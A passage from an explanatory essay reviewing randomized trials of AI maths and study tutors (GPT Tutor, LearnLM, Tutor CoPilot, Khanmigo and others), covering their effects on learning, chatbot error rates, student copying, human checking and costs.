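- The "GPT Base" group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Its prompt contained the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same model with a longer prompt. Teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and the prompt told the model to give hints and never the full solution.

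In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor's prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a possible mistake, taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. If the student had made no progress, the prompt instructed the model to start by asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimated effects in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

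| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The margin of error for that effect runs from about 3 points below the control group to 2 points above, so a large benefit is unlikely.

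Students' own impressions did not match these results. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

### Was it the errors or the copying?

When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong 42% of the time, and its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time.

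These errors hurt the students' practice scores. On problems that the plain chatbot always got right, access to it raised scores by about 36 points. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, students scored about 9 points lower than the control group. GPT Tutor raised scores by at least about 34 points on both kinds of problem. Its lead in practice scores therefore came almost entirely from the problems the plain chatbot got wrong, which suggests that the teachers' solutions worked as intended.

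Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores to copying. If false explanations had misled students, scores should have fallen most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot had reasoned about wrongly, but they found no significant evidence of this. During practice, students also did about as badly when the chatbot made arithmetic errors, which they could have caught, as when its reasoning was wrong. Their most common message to the chatbot just asked for the answer.

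At the chatbot's average error rates, the estimates imply that its errors account for about 2 of the 5.5 points lost in the exam (0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9), and everything else, including copying, for the other 3.5. None of these figures is precise enough to rule out zero. The researchers also measured error rates by querying the chatbot themselves, so they did not track which errors each student saw. Copying looks like the larger cause, but the trial doesn't show that the errors were harmless.

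A disclaimer addresses only the smaller part of this loss. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives a student no reason to avoid copying a correct answer, and the tutor that asked some students in Toronto to be careful didn't give them one either. Better models don't fix this. A current model would probably answer nearly all of these problems correctly, so copying would be a safer way to finish the practice and might become more common.

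GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions and also gave hints instead of revealing them, so the trial can't show which of these two measures prevented the loss. A fourth group, using a chatbot that had the solutions and could reveal them, would have separated their effects. The exam followed the practice in the same session, so the trial also doesn't show how long the harm or the protection lasts.

### A human tutor between the model and the student

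In the trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a human tutor read every message before a pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, who used Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week in May and June 2025. Whenever a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 pupils, this was a hint Eedi had written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM under a tutor's supervision, and the platform chose between the two at random each time.

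The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts after changing no more than two characters, often to delete an emoji. They found five factual errors, which were a tiny part of what they corrected. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44%, because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a pupil had understood the point and wanted to move on. About a fifth of the edits changed the tone.

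| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on the second try | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second column of figures tests learning better, because pupils had to solve something new without help. They did better on it after either kind of tutoring than after the hints. The 5.5-point advantage of supervised LearnLM over a human tutor alone is less certain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Several tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they also used these when tutoring without it, the true advantage may be somewhat larger than the trial found.

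The trial can't show how pupils would have done with unchecked messages. It also doesn't show how reliably tutors catch errors, because nobody planted any. Tutors who have just approved dozens of good drafts could easily miss an error, as most doctors did in the simulation with patient messages.

Tutor CoPilot uses AI to advise a human tutor, who teaches the student by text chat. When the student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button for help. The program removes names, sends the recent messages to a language model and shows three possible replies based on how experienced teachers handle such mistakes. The tutor can use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

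Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested Tutor CoPilot with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, mostly from poorer families, in a school district in the southern United States. They gave a random half of the tutors access for about seven weeks. Pupils whose tutors had access passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for other pupils. Among pupils of the tutors whose employer had rated them lowest, the pass rate was 65% with access and 56% without. The 65% rate was about the same as that of the better tutors. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less empty praise.

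Wang and colleagues estimate that pupils were 14 percentage points more likely to pass if their tutor used the tool, which implies that tutors with access used it in only about three lessons out of ten. Some tutors found its suggestions "too smart" for the children and had to simplify them.

The researchers originally planned to judge the tool by end-of-year maths scores, which did not improve significantly. This is weak evidence against the tool, because pupils switched between tutors with and without it and most had little exposure to it. But the 4-point gain comes from a test taken within minutes of the tutoring, so it is limited evidence of what pupils remembered.

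### Larger trials without human checking

Until recently, few good experiments had tested AI in schools. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, none on students in American schools. They judged tools that guide students step by step to be more promising than general chatbots. The November update, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 papers with strong causal evidence.

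The longest trial tested Khanmigo, which, like GPT Tutor, gives hints instead of answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned grades within 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial maths lessons over two school years. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, which would move an average pupil up two or three places in a ranking of 100.

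That gain is about what earlier research predicts for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI, so the chatbot may have contributed little. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. A tutor that refuses to give answers prevents one kind of over-reliance, but pupils who want the answer may stop asking. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that pupils in two other districts also used an AI tutor too little for researchers to find out whether it worked.

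A second experiment in the same Tennessee district isolated the effect of the AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 pupils the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. A random half also had an AI tutor that avoided direct answers. Some pupils, also chosen at random, had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This rule makes copying less useful because the pupil still has to solve the next question.

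Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. A week later, everyone took a short test without AI. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those who had used the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the type of question they had practised first, and no higher on the corresponding question they hadn't practised. The gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of practising at all, and the comparison group had everything except the AI.

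The worst result comes from a study of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several subjects, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). In sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Activity in the online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The lower grades suggest that students skipped useful work, though some of the drop in activity might be harmless if they asked the tutor about things they would otherwise have looked up in the course system. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

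Other trials are more encouraging. *StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor and an hour with a human tutor produced equivalent gains, to within a quarter of a standard deviation, on questions from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. That margin is about four times the yearly gain in the Khanmigo trial. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that British pupils who revised for GCSE science with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group never took the final test, and the result could be misleading if different kinds of pupils dropped out of each group.

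How students use AI may matter more than whether they have it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students given AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. This fits the Turkish results, where students who mostly asked for answers did worst.

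The main outcomes in these trials were learning or engagement, not the number of false statements. A tutor could raise average scores while teaching a few students a false rule, without the average showing it.

### Keeping answers to the course material

A school can have its chatbot tutor retrieve passages from the textbook and lecture notes and answer only from those. One advantage is that its answers are more likely to match the course's conventions. If a course counts 0 as a natural number, a tutor that relies on its general training may tell students that 0 isn't one. Many other courses use that definition, but it would be wrong in these students' exam.

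The restriction is less useful when the answer requires reasoning about the student's own work. Models can misjudge that work even when the prompt contains the correct solution, as happened in the Munich statistics exam and the logic experiment.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment that measured learning with such a tutor. In Berlin, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, some could also question a GPT-4 tutor from the start, and others could question it after ten minutes of reading alone. The tutor retrieved passages from the course material. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor.

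Students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on average. Those who had access from the start did best, scoring 0.34 standard deviations above students with only the text. Those who had to wait ten minutes did not score significantly higher than the text-only group, although Fischer and colleagues had expected the wait to help by making students read first. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = .066), so it is too early to advise teachers against making students read first.

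The experiment had no group using the same chatbot without retrieval, so it shows that this tutor helped, but not whether restricting it to course material made its answers more accurate or contributed to the gain. *AI Tutors in Higher Education*, which describes a field experiment with a similar tutor, says that experimental evidence on such systems is scarce. A direct test would give two groups the same model, turn retrieval off for one, count the errors in both sets of conversations and test the students again some weeks later.

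### Teaching students to check

Schools could also teach students how to check an AI's answers. For example, students could learn to test the formula for a derivative at several values of x, or to look up every reference in a history essay. None of the trials above compared students who had such lessons with students who didn't, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Some of the evidence is discouraging. Planted errors lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on AI. The Turkish students knew enough arithmetic to find the chatbot's mistakes but seem to have copied them anyway. A lesson on how to check answers would have helped them only if it also gave them a reason to check.

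In the Purdue algorithms course, looking for ChatGPT's errors did not noticeably harm students' exam results, which is somewhat encouraging. But the exams tested algorithms, so they did not measure whether students had become better at noticing errors without being told to look.

Researchers could test whether the skill lasts by teaching half the classes in a school to check answers, waiting a few months, and then planting a few errors in an AI tutor's answers without warning the students. Some of the errors should be in a subject that the lessons didn't cover, because a student who has learned to check a derivative may not know how to check a claim about the causes of the First World War.

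### What does the checking cost?

Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo programme at roughly $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor per year, on top of the tutor's pay.

The LearnLM trial could not measure how much tutors' time supervision saves, although 82% of the tutors named supporting several students at once as its most useful feature. Checking every message is hard to extend to a whole school system, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a pupil gets 15 AI messages in a lesson, and a tutor who earns $30 an hour takes 20 seconds to check each one. The checks would take five minutes and cost $2.50 per lesson. One lesson a week for 36 weeks would cost $90 per pupil, and daily lessons would cost $450, thirty times the price of Khanmigo.

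The tutors who checked LearnLM's messages found a factual error in about one message in 720. At that rate, a tutor who checks 180 messages an hour and earns $30 an hour would take four hours, at a cost of $120, to find one factual error. This calculation slightly understates the value of the tutors' work, because most of their edits improved the conversation in other ways.

Some checks cost much less because people don't have to repeat them for every student. In the test by Pardos and Bhandari, taking the most common of ten solutions removed most of the algebra errors. This needs more computing but no extra staff. Teachers can also write solutions and common mistakes into the prompt, as they did for GPT Tutor. If a teacher on the same pay spent half an hour on a problem that 1,000 students then used, the work would cost 1.5 cents per student. But this only works for problems the teacher has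 chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover questions students think up themselves.
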